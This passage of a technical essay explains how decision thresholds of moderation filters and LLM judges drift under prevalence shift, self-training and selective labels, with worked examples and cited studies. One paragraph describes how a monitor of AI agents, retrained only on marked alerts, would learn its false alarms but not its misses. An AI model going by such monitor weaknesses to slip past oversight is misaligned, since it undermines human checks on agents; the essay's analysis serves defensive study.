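A calibration layer can move the effective threshold without changing the model, by resetting the cut-off or rescaling the scores. Whether the threshold moves in the direction that lowers costs or the opposite way depends on the recalibration procedure.

### Flagging a fixed share of cases

The simplest procedure is an alert budget, which flags a fixed share of cases, those with the highest scores, often because reviewers can handle only so many. At 10% prevalence and a threshold of 1.5, the comment filter flags 12.9% of comments. Suppose the operator fixes that share and prevalence then halves to 5%. High scores become rarer, so the software lowers the threshold to about 1.30 to keep flagging 12.9%. The false-alarm rate rises from 6.7% to 9.6%, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from about 53% to 29%.

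If a miss costs 3.3 times as much as a false alarm, the cost-minimising threshold instead rises to about 1.87. For 1,000 comments at 5% prevalence, counting each false alarm as 1, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Threshold | Violations caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alert budget | 1.30 | 38 | 91 | 132 |
| Threshold left at 1.5 | 1.50 | 35 | 63 | 115 |
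| Cost-minimising threshold | 1.87 | 28 | 29 | 103 |

Leaving the threshold unchanged results in a lower total cost than adjusting it to keep to the budget. Keeping to the budget also moves the threshold in the wrong direction when violations surge. At 20% prevalence, it raises the threshold to about 1.91, so the filter catches only 54% of violations. The cost-minimising threshold would instead fall to 1.09 and catch 82%.

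Under an alert budget, the filter flags comments based only on their rank among recent ones, so as clear violations become rare, it starts to flag milder comments. A similar shift occurs with the blue dots, and range-frequency theory proposes a similar mechanism for it.

A budget can still be the right choice. If flagged comments go to reviewers who are already on duty, a false alarm uses little more than time the operator has already paid for, and the lower threshold catches three more violations than a threshold of 1.5 would. If the filter removes flagged comments automatically, this justification no longer applies, and more people have acceptable comments removed because others are behaving better.

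The threshold also fluctuates by chance. If the software sets the threshold to flag the top 12.9% of the last 1,000 comments, the threshold has a standard error of about 0.07 even when the mix of comments is constant. With the last 100 comments, the standard error is about 0.22.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

A better procedure estimates the new prevalence and works out what each score now means. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to do this without labels for the new cases. Their method needs a classifier that returns probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that a comment violates the rule, $\pi$ the prevalence in training and $\pi'$ the new prevalence, the corrected probability is

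$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

At the same costs, the filter should flag any comment with at least a 23% probability of being a violation. At 10% prevalence, a comment at 1.5 on the evidence scale has exactly that probability. When prevalence falls to 5%, the formula lowers that comment's probability to about 12.5%. The cut-off stays at 23%, but a comment now needs to be at 1.87 to reach it, so the effective threshold moves to the cost-minimising position for the new prevalence.

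Usually nobody knows the new prevalence, so Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate of the new one.
2. Correct every recent score with the formula, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

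In the comment filter, the first pass over a large sample would lower the estimate from 10% to about 8%, and further passes would bring it to 5%. Each pass uses the original scores and the training prevalence, so an error in one week's estimate need not carry over to the next.

Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then applied them to medical data in which one class made up 20% of cases. Correcting for the estimated prevalence raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Using the true prevalence would have given 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%.

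In an artificial task where the mix had not changed, correction reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore recommend running a statistical test first and correcting only if it finds a significant change. On the artificial data, the test detected every change in the mix, even the smallest, from 50% to 40% or 60%, and raised no false alarm in the ten runs without a change.

### Estimating prevalence from verdicts alone

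Some systems return only verdicts, or probabilities that nobody should trust. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate prevalence from a classifier's known error rates instead. The idea is older than machine learning, and they trace it to a 1966 paper on screening tests in epidemiology. With two classes, the share of cases the filter flags is $r = \pi' H + (1-\pi')F$, where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Solving for the prevalence gives

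$$\pi' = \frac{r - F}{H - F}$$

If the comment filter's threshold stays at 1.5 and its flag rate falls from 12.9% to 9.8%, the new prevalence is (9.8 − 6.7)/(69.1 − 6.7), or about 5%. The operator can put this number into the correction formula without retraining the classifier, though Lipton and colleagues use it to retrain with new class weights. The method works even for a biased classifier, as long as it flags violations and acceptable comments at different rates.

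Automatic recalibration needs many recent cases. With 1,000 recent comments and a true prevalence of 5%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The cost-minimising threshold is 2.35 at the low end of that interval and 1.62 at the high end. A longer window makes the estimate more precise but less current, a trade-off that Lipton and colleagues left for future work. An operator who recalibrates every day on a small sample may move the threshold more than real changes in prevalence justify.

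### When the cases within a class change

Both methods assume that only the proportions of violating and acceptable comments have changed, and that each kind looks the same as before. Researchers call this kind of change label shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists medical screening and fraud detection as settings where it arises naturally. The assumption is plausible for a disease, which tends to produce the same symptoms however many people have it, but less so for comments, because people change how they write.

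Suppose an election makes acceptable comments more heated, so that their average score rises to 0.5, as in the earlier example, while prevalence stays at 10%. At a threshold of 1.5, the filter flags 21% of comments. The confusion-matrix formula counts all the extra flags as new violations and gives a prevalence estimate of 23%. The software then lowers the threshold to about 1.0, which raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 31%. The cost-minimising threshold for the new comments is about 1.92, so the software should have raised the threshold. The EM algorithm would also overestimate prevalence, since it too treats higher scores as a sign of more violations.

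Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. The operator reweights the old labelled cases to match the estimated prevalence and compares them with the recent cases. If only the prevalence has changed, the two sets should look alike. In the election example they would differ, because the reweighted set would contain too many extreme comments and too few moderately heated ones.

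Another option is to weaken the assumption. The method in *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. Acceptable comments might be divided into calm and heated ones, with the heated share rising before an election. The method would handle the example above if the training data already contained enough heated but acceptable comments, though it could not handle a new kind of insult.

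### What happens when the threshold stays put

These corrections can fail, so it matters how much harm an operator risks by leaving the threshold alone. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested this with models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. They set a confidence cut-off so that the model would decide about 80% of cases itself and leave the rest to a human, then resampled the test data to vary the mix of classes.

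On average, little changed. Of the cases it decided, Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, got 20.5% wrong on a financial-sentiment dataset with the original mix, and an average of 20.9% wrong across 200 moderately shifted mixes. On questions that it had to sort by type, the error rate rose from 3.1% to 3.9%. The share of cases it decided itself changed by at most 1.9 percentage points on any of the five datasets.

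Some mixes had large effects, in both directions, that don't show in the averages. One mix raised the error rate of another model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 35 points on financial sentiment, and the worst mix for Jev on a hate-speech dataset raised its error rate by 22 points. An operator faces one mix at a time, so the average is only partly reassuring.

Iqbal and colleagues also tried EM correction. Because Jev had no training data for these tasks, and therefore no training prevalence, they used its average prediction on a separate set of cases as the starting point. On financial sentiment, correction reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.107 to 0.089. When they started from the true class shares instead, the error rose to 0.172.

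The true shares do worse because Jev habitually underrates neutral news, giving it an average probability of 41% although 59.5% of the items are neutral. When EM starts from the true shares, it treats this bias as a change in the mix and adjusts for it. An operator who corrects an LLM judge's scores this way should start from the judge's own average on a reference set, even if better prevalence figures are available.

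A few labelled cases would help more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM alone reduced Jev's calibration error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled data before running EM reduced it to 0.071. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers created every shift by resampling, which left the cases within each class unchanged.

### Adjusting the cut-off after each outcome

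If the right answer becomes known after each decision, the software can adjust without estimating prevalence at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed such a method. It builds on conformal inference, in which a model returns a set of plausible answers, and a cut-off determines how plausible an answer must be to enter the set. The goal might be for the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Standard conformal inference sets the cut-off from past errors, which works only if new cases resemble old ones. Gibbs and Candès add an update after each case:

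$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level that the software uses for case $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ produces a larger set. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size, $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore holds steady when there is one miss for every nine successes. A larger step size makes the level adapt to changes faster but also fluctuate more.

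Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target whatever the data do. The level can't go far below 0, because the set then contains every answer and can't miss, or far above 1, because the set is then empty and always misses. The total movement of the level is $\gamma$ times the accumulated difference between the target and the actual errors, so that difference must stay bounded too. After $T$ cases,

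$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With a starting level of 0.1, the bound is about 181 divided by the number of cases. The gap can therefore be at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The method worked well in a test on stock prices, where the outcome is known every day. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets with a fixed level often failed to contain the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive sets contained it close to the target 90% of the time.

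The method keeps the error rate at its guaranteed level by moving the threshold. Suppose the comment filter used a similar rule to hold its false-alarm rate at 6.7%, raising the threshold after each false alarm and lowering it slightly after each acceptable comment it passed. In the election example, the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. The false-alarm rate would return to 6.7%, but the filter would catch only 50% of violations instead of 69%, and it would usually pass a comment at 1.8, which it used to flag. The new threshold happens to be close to the cost-minimising threshold of 1.92, but the update rule does not include costs.

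The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), because it holds only as a long-run average over the stream. A filter that passed 933 acceptable comments in a row and then flagged the next 67 acceptable ones would have a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

The need for outcomes is a bigger obstacle in moderation because violations that the filter misses often go unreported. If the software counted every unreported case as a success, the original update would take 1,800 cases to raise the level from 0.1 to 1, leaving the prediction sets empty. A filter that used this method to hold its miss rate steady would keep raising its threshold as long as nobody reported a missed violation.

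### Adapting a model while it runs

Some methods go further and adjust the model's internal processing to the incoming cases, again without labels. Researchers call this test-time adaptation and have mostly studied it in image recognition, where it helps models classify images affected by blur, noise or bad weather.

Many image models contain layers that rescale internal values using an average and a spread, which are normally stored from training. The mildest form of adaptation recomputes these two figures from the current batch and leaves the learned weights unchanged. As *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) points out, each image's prediction then depends on the other images in its batch.

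Suppose a simple version of the comment filter flags any comment that scores more than 1.3 above the average of a large batch. At 10% prevalence the average score is 0.2, so the threshold is 1.5. At 5% prevalence the average is 0.1 and the threshold falls to 1.4, whereas the cost-minimising threshold rises. In a batch where half the comments are violations, the threshold would be 2.3.

Other methods also update some of the model's weights, often to make its predictions more confident. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared three methods on images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Adaptation raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. Each method did worse than the unadapted model in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mainly where the damage was slight and the model was already at least 90% accurate. None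 of the methods collapsed over 256 consecutive batches. But the benchmark contains equal numbers of each class, so these results may not apply to streams in which some classes are rare.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) found that methods rewarding confidence amplify an existing imbalance in a model's predictions, until eventually the model gives every case the same answer.

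Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a related method, in which a model learns from its own predictions, on deliberately skewed streams. At any time, 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, and the 50 common classes changed with each type of damage. They compared ordinary adaptation with a version that rescales recent predictions towards equal shares for all classes before the model learns from them. The average error rates over three runs were:

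| Speed of adaptation | Ordinary | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% |

At high speed, two of the three ordinary runs collapsed. The damage remained after the stream ended, when the error rate on clean images averaged 76.4% without balancing and 21.1% with it. At low speed, balancing made the results slightly worse. Amar and Lindenbaum note that equal shares can hinder a model that is already adapting stably when only some of the classes are present.

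Other methods can also lose accuracy when they assume the wrong class mix. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), dividing out the class shares from training improved accuracy when the stream had become balanced, but reduced it when the stream kept the old imbalance. Similarly, a comment filter that aimed for equal shares of violations and acceptable comments would push many acceptable comments towards a flag if only 10% of comments were violations.

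The order of cases also matters. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025), the accuracy of DeYO, an existing method, fell below 20% on a 100-class benchmark when images of the same class tended to arrive together. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) introduces a more robust method, whose accuracy changed by less than half a point when only the class mix changed, even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

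Some methods deliberately use the order in which cases arrive. If the last ten images were all dogs, the next blurry one is probably a dog too. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Most of them stayed close to the unadapted model on ordered streams and got worse as the ordering became stronger. The method MOON judges cases jointly and estimates the current mix of classes. When images arrived one class at a time, it reached 71% accuracy, well ahead of the others. In moderation, the same approach would make a filter more likely to flag a mild insult because it arrived just after ten threats from other people.

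## How retraining on a system's own decisions moves the boundary

Operators often retrain a deployed model so that it keeps up with new kinds of cases. The easiest training data to get are the cases the system has already decided, but training on them changes the model's weights to reflect its old verdicts, and starting a fresh context or clearing the memory can't undo that. This can happen through two feedback loops. In self-training, the system's verdicts become the labels for its next version. In the other, the labels are true outcomes, but the operator learns them only for cases decided one way, such as the loans a bank granted.

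### When verdicts become training labels

Suppose the comment filter starts with a threshold of 1.5 and a prevalence of 10%. Each month, the operator treats the filter's verdicts as correct labels and sets the new threshold midway between the average score of the flagged comments and the average score of the passed ones. In the first month these averages are 2.24 and −0.10, so the threshold drops to 1.07. Repeating the procedure gives:

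| Retraining rounds | Threshold | Comments flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 12.9% | 69% | 6.7% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 21.0% | 82% | 14.2% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 27.6% | 88% | 20.8% | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 32.4% | 91% | 25.8% | −0.35 |

After three rounds, the filter flags two and a half times as many comments as it did at first, even though people post the same mix throughout and nobody supplies new information about them. Each time the threshold falls, the flagged group gains some milder comments and the passed group loses its harshest ones. Both averages drop, so the midpoint between them drops too. The threshold falls more and more slowly and stops at about 0.34, where the filter flags 43% of comments.

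Accuracy falls from 91% to 76% over the three rounds, but $d'$ is still 2, so moving the threshold back to 1.5 would restore accuracy to 91%. An operator who looked only at accuracy might conclude that retraining had ruined the model and discard it.

### What produces the slide

Two features of the example matter most. The first is that the groups differ in size, because the threshold moves into the larger group. If half of all comments were violations, the same procedure would move the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, the midpoint between the two true averages, and leave it there. If 90% were violations and the threshold started at 0.5, it would rise to 1.35 in three rounds.

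The midpoint rule also ignores prevalence and costs. Even with perfect labels it would choose 1.0 instead of 1.5, so the rule causes part of the drop and the filter's own labels cause the rest. Labelling cases by the current threshold and then moving the threshold to the midpoint is k-means clustering, a standard way to split unlabelled data into groups. After the first threshold is set, the procedure uses no information about what counts as harassment or a threat.

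A different training rule could leave the threshold alone. If the operator chose the threshold that best reproduces the filter's verdicts, it would be 1.5 every time. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, that labelling all the new cases at once produces a classifier that performs like the original. The usual algorithm therefore labels only the cases the model is most confident about, adds them to the original human-labelled set, retrains and repeats.

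In the example, retraining only on confident cases slows the threshold's drift but doesn't stop it. If the operator uses only comments that score at least 1 point above or below the current threshold, it goes to 1.29, 1.15 and 1.05. Confidence can also reinforce itself. *Self-Supervised Learning from Semantically Imprecise Data* (Brust, Barz and Denzler, 2021) describes how a prediction of 0.73 becomes a training label of 1.0, which makes the model more confident about the same image next time and more likely to choose the same label again.

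Retraining on probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions can make the boundary more stable. For example, a comment with a 23% chance of being a violation would count as 23% of a violation and 77% of an acceptable comment. If those probabilities are right, the weighted averages are exactly 2 and 0 in every round, and the midpoint rule stays at 1.0 once it gets there. However, a model that learns to reproduce its own probabilities may also fail to adjust to a real change in the cases.

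### When self-training follows a real change

Following real change is the main reason to use self-training on a live stream. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a model that starts with labelled data and then retrains on its own labels as the cases gradually change. Their guarantee requires several conditions:

- At every stage, some linear classifier can separate nearly all the cases with room to spare.
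- No case moves far in one round, compared with the gap that training tries to keep between the boundary and the data.
- The share of each class stays the same.
- Training limits the size of the model's weights (regularisation) and uses yes-or-no labels.
- Training uses a loss that caps the influence of any one case.

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss after $T$ rounds is at most

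$$L_T \le \beta^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the starting loss, $n$ the number of unlabelled cases per round, $B$ a limit on the typical size of the inputs, $R$ the limit on the weights and $\rho$ the largest shift in one round. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is never below the error rate. The target gap in training is $1/R$, so the bound gets worse as the shift approaches that gap.

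Since $\beta$ is at least 2, the bound at least doubles every round. With a starting loss of 1%, unlimited data and very small shifts, it reaches 64% after five rounds and passes 100% after six, when it is no longer informative. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss itself, not just the bound, grows exponentially, to at least $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^T\alpha_0$ after $2T$ rounds, up to a ceiling of 50%. A model that starts at 1% could reach 50% in 14 rounds. If the cases don't change, the loss grows at most linearly, to no more than 15% after 14 rounds.

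These are worst cases, and the experimental results were much better. In one experiment, a model classified portraits of American high-school seniors by gender. After training on photographs from 1905 to 1935, it classified 75% of those from 1969 to 1973 correctly. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training forward through the years in between instead raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees, self-training through the intermediate angles raised accuracy from 32% to 88%.

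The kind of change mattered as much as its speed. In another version of the digit experiment, the intermediate sets mixed upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones and contained no partly rotated digits. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy. A new coded insult spreading through a forum looks more like this second version. It doesn't develop gradually from an insult the filter already catches, so the filter would probably keep labelling it acceptable and train on that label.

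The guarantee also does not cover changes in prevalence, because it assumes constant class shares. This is a serious gap for a filter when violations become rarer among the cases it processes.

Without regularisation, a model retrained on its own labels can fit them perfectly by not changing. When Kumar and colleagues switched regularisation off, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 84% to 46% in a matched comparison. A model has to be able to depart from its old decisions to follow a real change, but when it has only its own labels to learn from, the same ability may let it shift when nothing has changed.

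They also prove a more encouraging result for two bell-shaped clusters. Given unlimited unlabelled data and small enough shifts, a classifier that starts near the best one ends up at the best one. But the classifiers in that proof have no adjustable threshold, because their boundary always passes through the midpoint between the clusters and only its direction can change.

Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, also allowed the threshold to move. When the two classes were equally common, many rounds of self-training did almost as well as training on the same amount of correctly labelled data. When one class was rarer, self-training still improved the direction of the boundary but could put it in the wrong position, because the bias, a constant the classifier adds to each score, could become too small compared with the weights. If violations are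 the rarer class, this would bring the boundary closer to the midpoint and lower the threshold, as in the comment filter.

Takahashi's remedy was to keep the bias fixed at its value in the first classifier and to move gradually from soft labels to hard ones. With both changes, self-training performed nearly as well as training on true labels, even when the classes were very unequal in size. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, though its predictions matched simulations well. The results are useful evidence that retraining can improve a model's skill while misplacing its threshold, and that an operator can handle the two separately.

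### When only one kind of decision reveals the outcome

True outcomes are better labels than the system's own decisions, but those decisions often determine whether anyone sees the outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. In medicine the same problem is called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper on patients who receive a definitive test only if a doctor suspects disease.

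The direction the boundary moves depends on which decision prevents the system from seeing the outcome. Suppose a bank lends to a group of applicants unless more than 10% of the group's last 50 loans defaulted. Refusing a loan here corresponds to flagging a comment. The group's true default rate is 8%, so the bank should keep lending, but there is a 21% chance that six or more of the 50 loans default. If they do, the bank stops lending to the group and sees no further outcomes that could reverse its decision. After four reviews, each with 50 new loans, the probability that the bank has stopped lending to the group is 61%.

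The bank corrects the opposite mistake, wrongly approving a group, because it keeps collecting outcomes from the loans it makes. If the group's true default rate is 12%, there is a 96% chance that the bank stops lending to it within four reviews. Since only the wrong refusals persist, the bank refuses more people over time and its threshold falls.

Information missing from the model's data may move the boundary in the opposite direction. Suppose judges release defendants with a long record only when something reassures them, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. A model given only the record learns from the released defendants that a long record is fairly safe, so it recommends releasing too many people. This bias comes from the judges' decisions, so it should fade if the model later makes all the decisions and is retrained on their outcomes.

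With alerts, the operator usually learns the outcome only of cases the system flags. Suppose reviewers check every comment the filter flags, and the operator records every passed comment as acceptable. The 31 violations per 1,000 comments that the filter misses then enter the training data labelled as acceptable. Suppose also that the retrained filter estimates the risk at each score from all comments within a quarter of a point of it, and flags a comment when that risk is at least 23%, the cost-minimising cut-off used earlier. The threshold would stay at about 1.5 with complete labels, but with these records it rises to 1.65, 1.75 and 1.82 over three rounds of retraining and settles near 2.05, where the filter catches only 48% of violations.

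The operator could instead leave the passed comments out of the training set. That creates the opposite risk, because 53% of the reviewed comments are violations. An operator who mistook this for the prevalence and used it in the formula for the cost-minimising threshold would lower the threshold to about 0.33.

The same records also make a poor test set. The only violations on record are those the filter flagged, so its hit rate on these records is 100%. The core difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

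### How small differences run away

Past decisions can also determine where anyone looks next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to areas where they have found crime before. Their model is an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to that area.
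2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of the two areas' relative crime rates. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, with probabilities that depend on the starting mix. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The estimate does not converge to equal crime rates, because an area with fewer visits also produces fewer recorded crimes.

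The outcome is more extreme if the rates differ even slightly. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second area approaches 100%, although only about 52% of the crime happens there. Each visit to the second area is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to the first, and each added ball makes another visit there more likely.

Crimes that residents report reduce the effect, since they enter the records regardless of where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the second area gets about 54% of visits in the long run under Ensign and colleagues' formula. The distortion grows with the difference between the areas and with the system's reliance on crimes that officers discover.

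In the urn model, run with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, the two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. The first area should have received 56.7% of police visits but ended up with all of them when the model counted only crimes that police discovered. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the areas' shares of visits varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right values.

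In moderation, the two areas could be two forums. Suppose a filter sends comments to reviewers and learns from the violations they find. If it sends more comments from one forum, reviewers find more violations there, and the filter becomes more likely to send later comments from that forum. Its effective threshold for review falls in that forum and rises in the other. The total number of comments under review can stay the same, in which case an average over both forums would not show the change.

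### Feedback loops in content moderation

Recent work on moderation includes more designs for retraining loops than measurements of where the threshold ends up after retraining. The designs still show which cases would supply the labels, and so which way the threshold would probably move.

*CoPE* (2025) introduces a 9-billion-parameter language model that labels content according to a written policy, and proposes that future versions learn from moderators' feedback, users' appeals and past moderation decisions. Appeals about removals come only from people whose comments the system removed. In the comment filter, if half of the people whose comments were wrongly flagged appealed, the operator would get 30 corrections from "flag" to "pass" per 1,000 comments, and none for the 31 missed violations. Training on these corrections alone would raise the threshold.

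*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor with a similar imbalance. It warns when an AI agent's task departs from its expected pattern. Users mark each alert as true or false, and the system retrains on the marks. A departure that produces no alert gets no mark, so the monitor would learn more about its false alarms than about its misses. The system does compare the original and retrained versions on a full evaluation before accepting a change, which should at least catch large shifts.

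*Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool that civil-society groups use to monitor Telegram. Users correct the labels shown next to messages, and the corrections help retrain a classifier or rewrite a language model's prompt. The paper notes that the system also needs positive feedback. If users respond only when a label annoys them, the training data will overstate how often the classifier is wrong, and which way the boundary moves will depend on which mistakes annoy them more.

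The opposite shift is more likely with *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for updating a toxicity classifier. When its monitors detect a relevant change, it retrains the classifier on selected hard cases, such as coded abuse and probable misses, instead of a random sample. Its stated priority is to keep catching toxic comments. A training set full of violations can make a model overestimate how common they are elsewhere. If the comment filter were trained on a set with 50% violations and nobody corrected for it, the cost-minimising formula would put the threshold at about 0.40 instead of 1.5. *DriftGuard* has a threshold calibration step, which would have to undo the effect of the selection.

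The most direct evidence for language models is still the experiment in which Dong and colleagues trained models to imitate altered copies of themselves. It shows that labels produced by one version of a model can pass its decision threshold on to the next, but not how far ordinary retraining would shift that threshold over many rounds.

### Random review, weighting and original labels

An operator can break both loops by having people review a small random share of all cases, whatever the system decided. This is fairly easy in moderation, because a reviewer can judge a passed comment without changing what happened to it. The work is tedious, though, because only about one in 28 comments the filter passes is a violation. The reviewers should also not see the filter's decision, which might sway them as old labels swayed GPT-4.1 in the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

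Random sampling is harder in lending because a bank can find out whether an applicant will repay only by granting the loan. A random sample therefore means lending to some people the bank expects to default. A court cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data.

Reviewers can concentrate on the more informative cases if the operator corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics, weights each case by one divided by its chance of review. Suppose reviewers read every flagged comment and a random 5% of passed ones. From 10,000 comments, they would find 691 violations among the flagged ones and about 15 among the passed ones. Each of those 15 counts 20 times, for roughly 300 violations among passed comments and the right total of about 1,000. The estimate for passed comments is noisy,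 with a standard error of about 77, but unbiased.

Ensign and colleagues used a version of this correction. If the system sends police to one area 90% of the time, the correction discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In their simulations, the urn then approached the true shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. They warn that the correction may fail if officers do not discover crime at its true rate in each area.

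Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely true of human decisions, because the cases that experts find obvious never receive the missing label. The chance of review also must not depend on anything hidden that affects the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only under assumptions of this kind, and otherwise gives a range of possible answers. Random review meets both requirements because the operator sets the chances.

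Where random decisions are unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can partly replace them. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The model selects some of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the two are then compared on how many of the defendants they released failed to appear. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* uses differences between decision rules to train classifiers. Neither approach works well for a single filter that applies the same threshold to everyone, because there is no second, more lenient decision-maker to learn from.

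Keeping original human labels in every round is the easiest remedy to add, but a small share of them has little effect. In the self-training example, the threshold ends at 0.34 with no original labels. If correctly labelled comments make up 10% of the training data in every round, it ends at about 0.47, and if they make up half, at about 0.78. Even with only correct labels, it would end at 1.0, because the midpoint rule ignores prevalence and how serious each kind of error is. Old labels can also keep the filter from adapting when the language of violations has changed.

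A small set of independent labels is better used to set the threshold after training. The operator can train the model on its own confident decisions, which may improve its ability to separate cases, and then choose the threshold using a recent random sample that people have labelled. The filter's errors can still affect which comments score highly, but they no longer determine the threshold.

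## Why a shifted threshold goes unnoticed

When the comment filter's threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.0, nothing breaks, and most verdicts still look reasonable on their own. The operator's usual checks can all come back normal, including the summary figures, the comparison with last month, the reviewers' spot checks, the filter's explanations and the test suite. Each can miss the shift for a different reason, but each would catch it under some conditions.

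### Summary figures that stay flat

AUROC depends only on how well the scores rank violating comments above acceptable ones. For two bell curves of equal spread a distance $d'$ apart, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The threshold does not appear in this formula, so the comment filter's AUROC is 0.92 whether the threshold is 1.5 or 0.5, although its false-alarm rate is 6.7% at 1.5 and 31% at 0.5. Similarly, batching made Gemma-4 flag far fewer comments but barely changed its AUROC.

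An LLM judge that returns only verdicts has no scores to rank. Its evaluators might instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of acceptable comments that the judge passes. Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold, but it can still hide a shift. In the comment filter, it is 81% at a threshold of 1.5, 84% at 1.0 and 81% again at 0.5. If the judge's threshold fell from 1.5 to 1.0, the judge would appear to have improved, and if it fell to 0.5, the judge would appear unchanged.

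AUROC does change if the shift affects some comments more than others. For example, an upgrade that raises the scores of mildly rude but acceptable comments would push some of them above real violations and lower the AUROC.

The flag rate is more sensitive. At 10% prevalence, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3 raises the share of flagged comments from 12.9% to 16.3%, which most operators would notice. But if prevalence falls to 5% at the same time, the flag rate stays at 12.9%, as it does under an alert budget. A decider that judges each case against recent ones may lower its threshold because violations have become rarer, so the two changes would tend to happen together and their effects on the flag rate would partly cancel.

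An operator who notices the flag rate rising can also misread the cause. The filter would also flag 16.3% of comments if its threshold were still 1.5 and prevalence had risen to about 15%, so the operator may conclude that people are behaving worse. Someone has to read the flagged comments to tell which change occurred. If the threshold has fallen, more of them will be acceptable by the original standard, and more appeals should succeed.

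### A baseline that moves too

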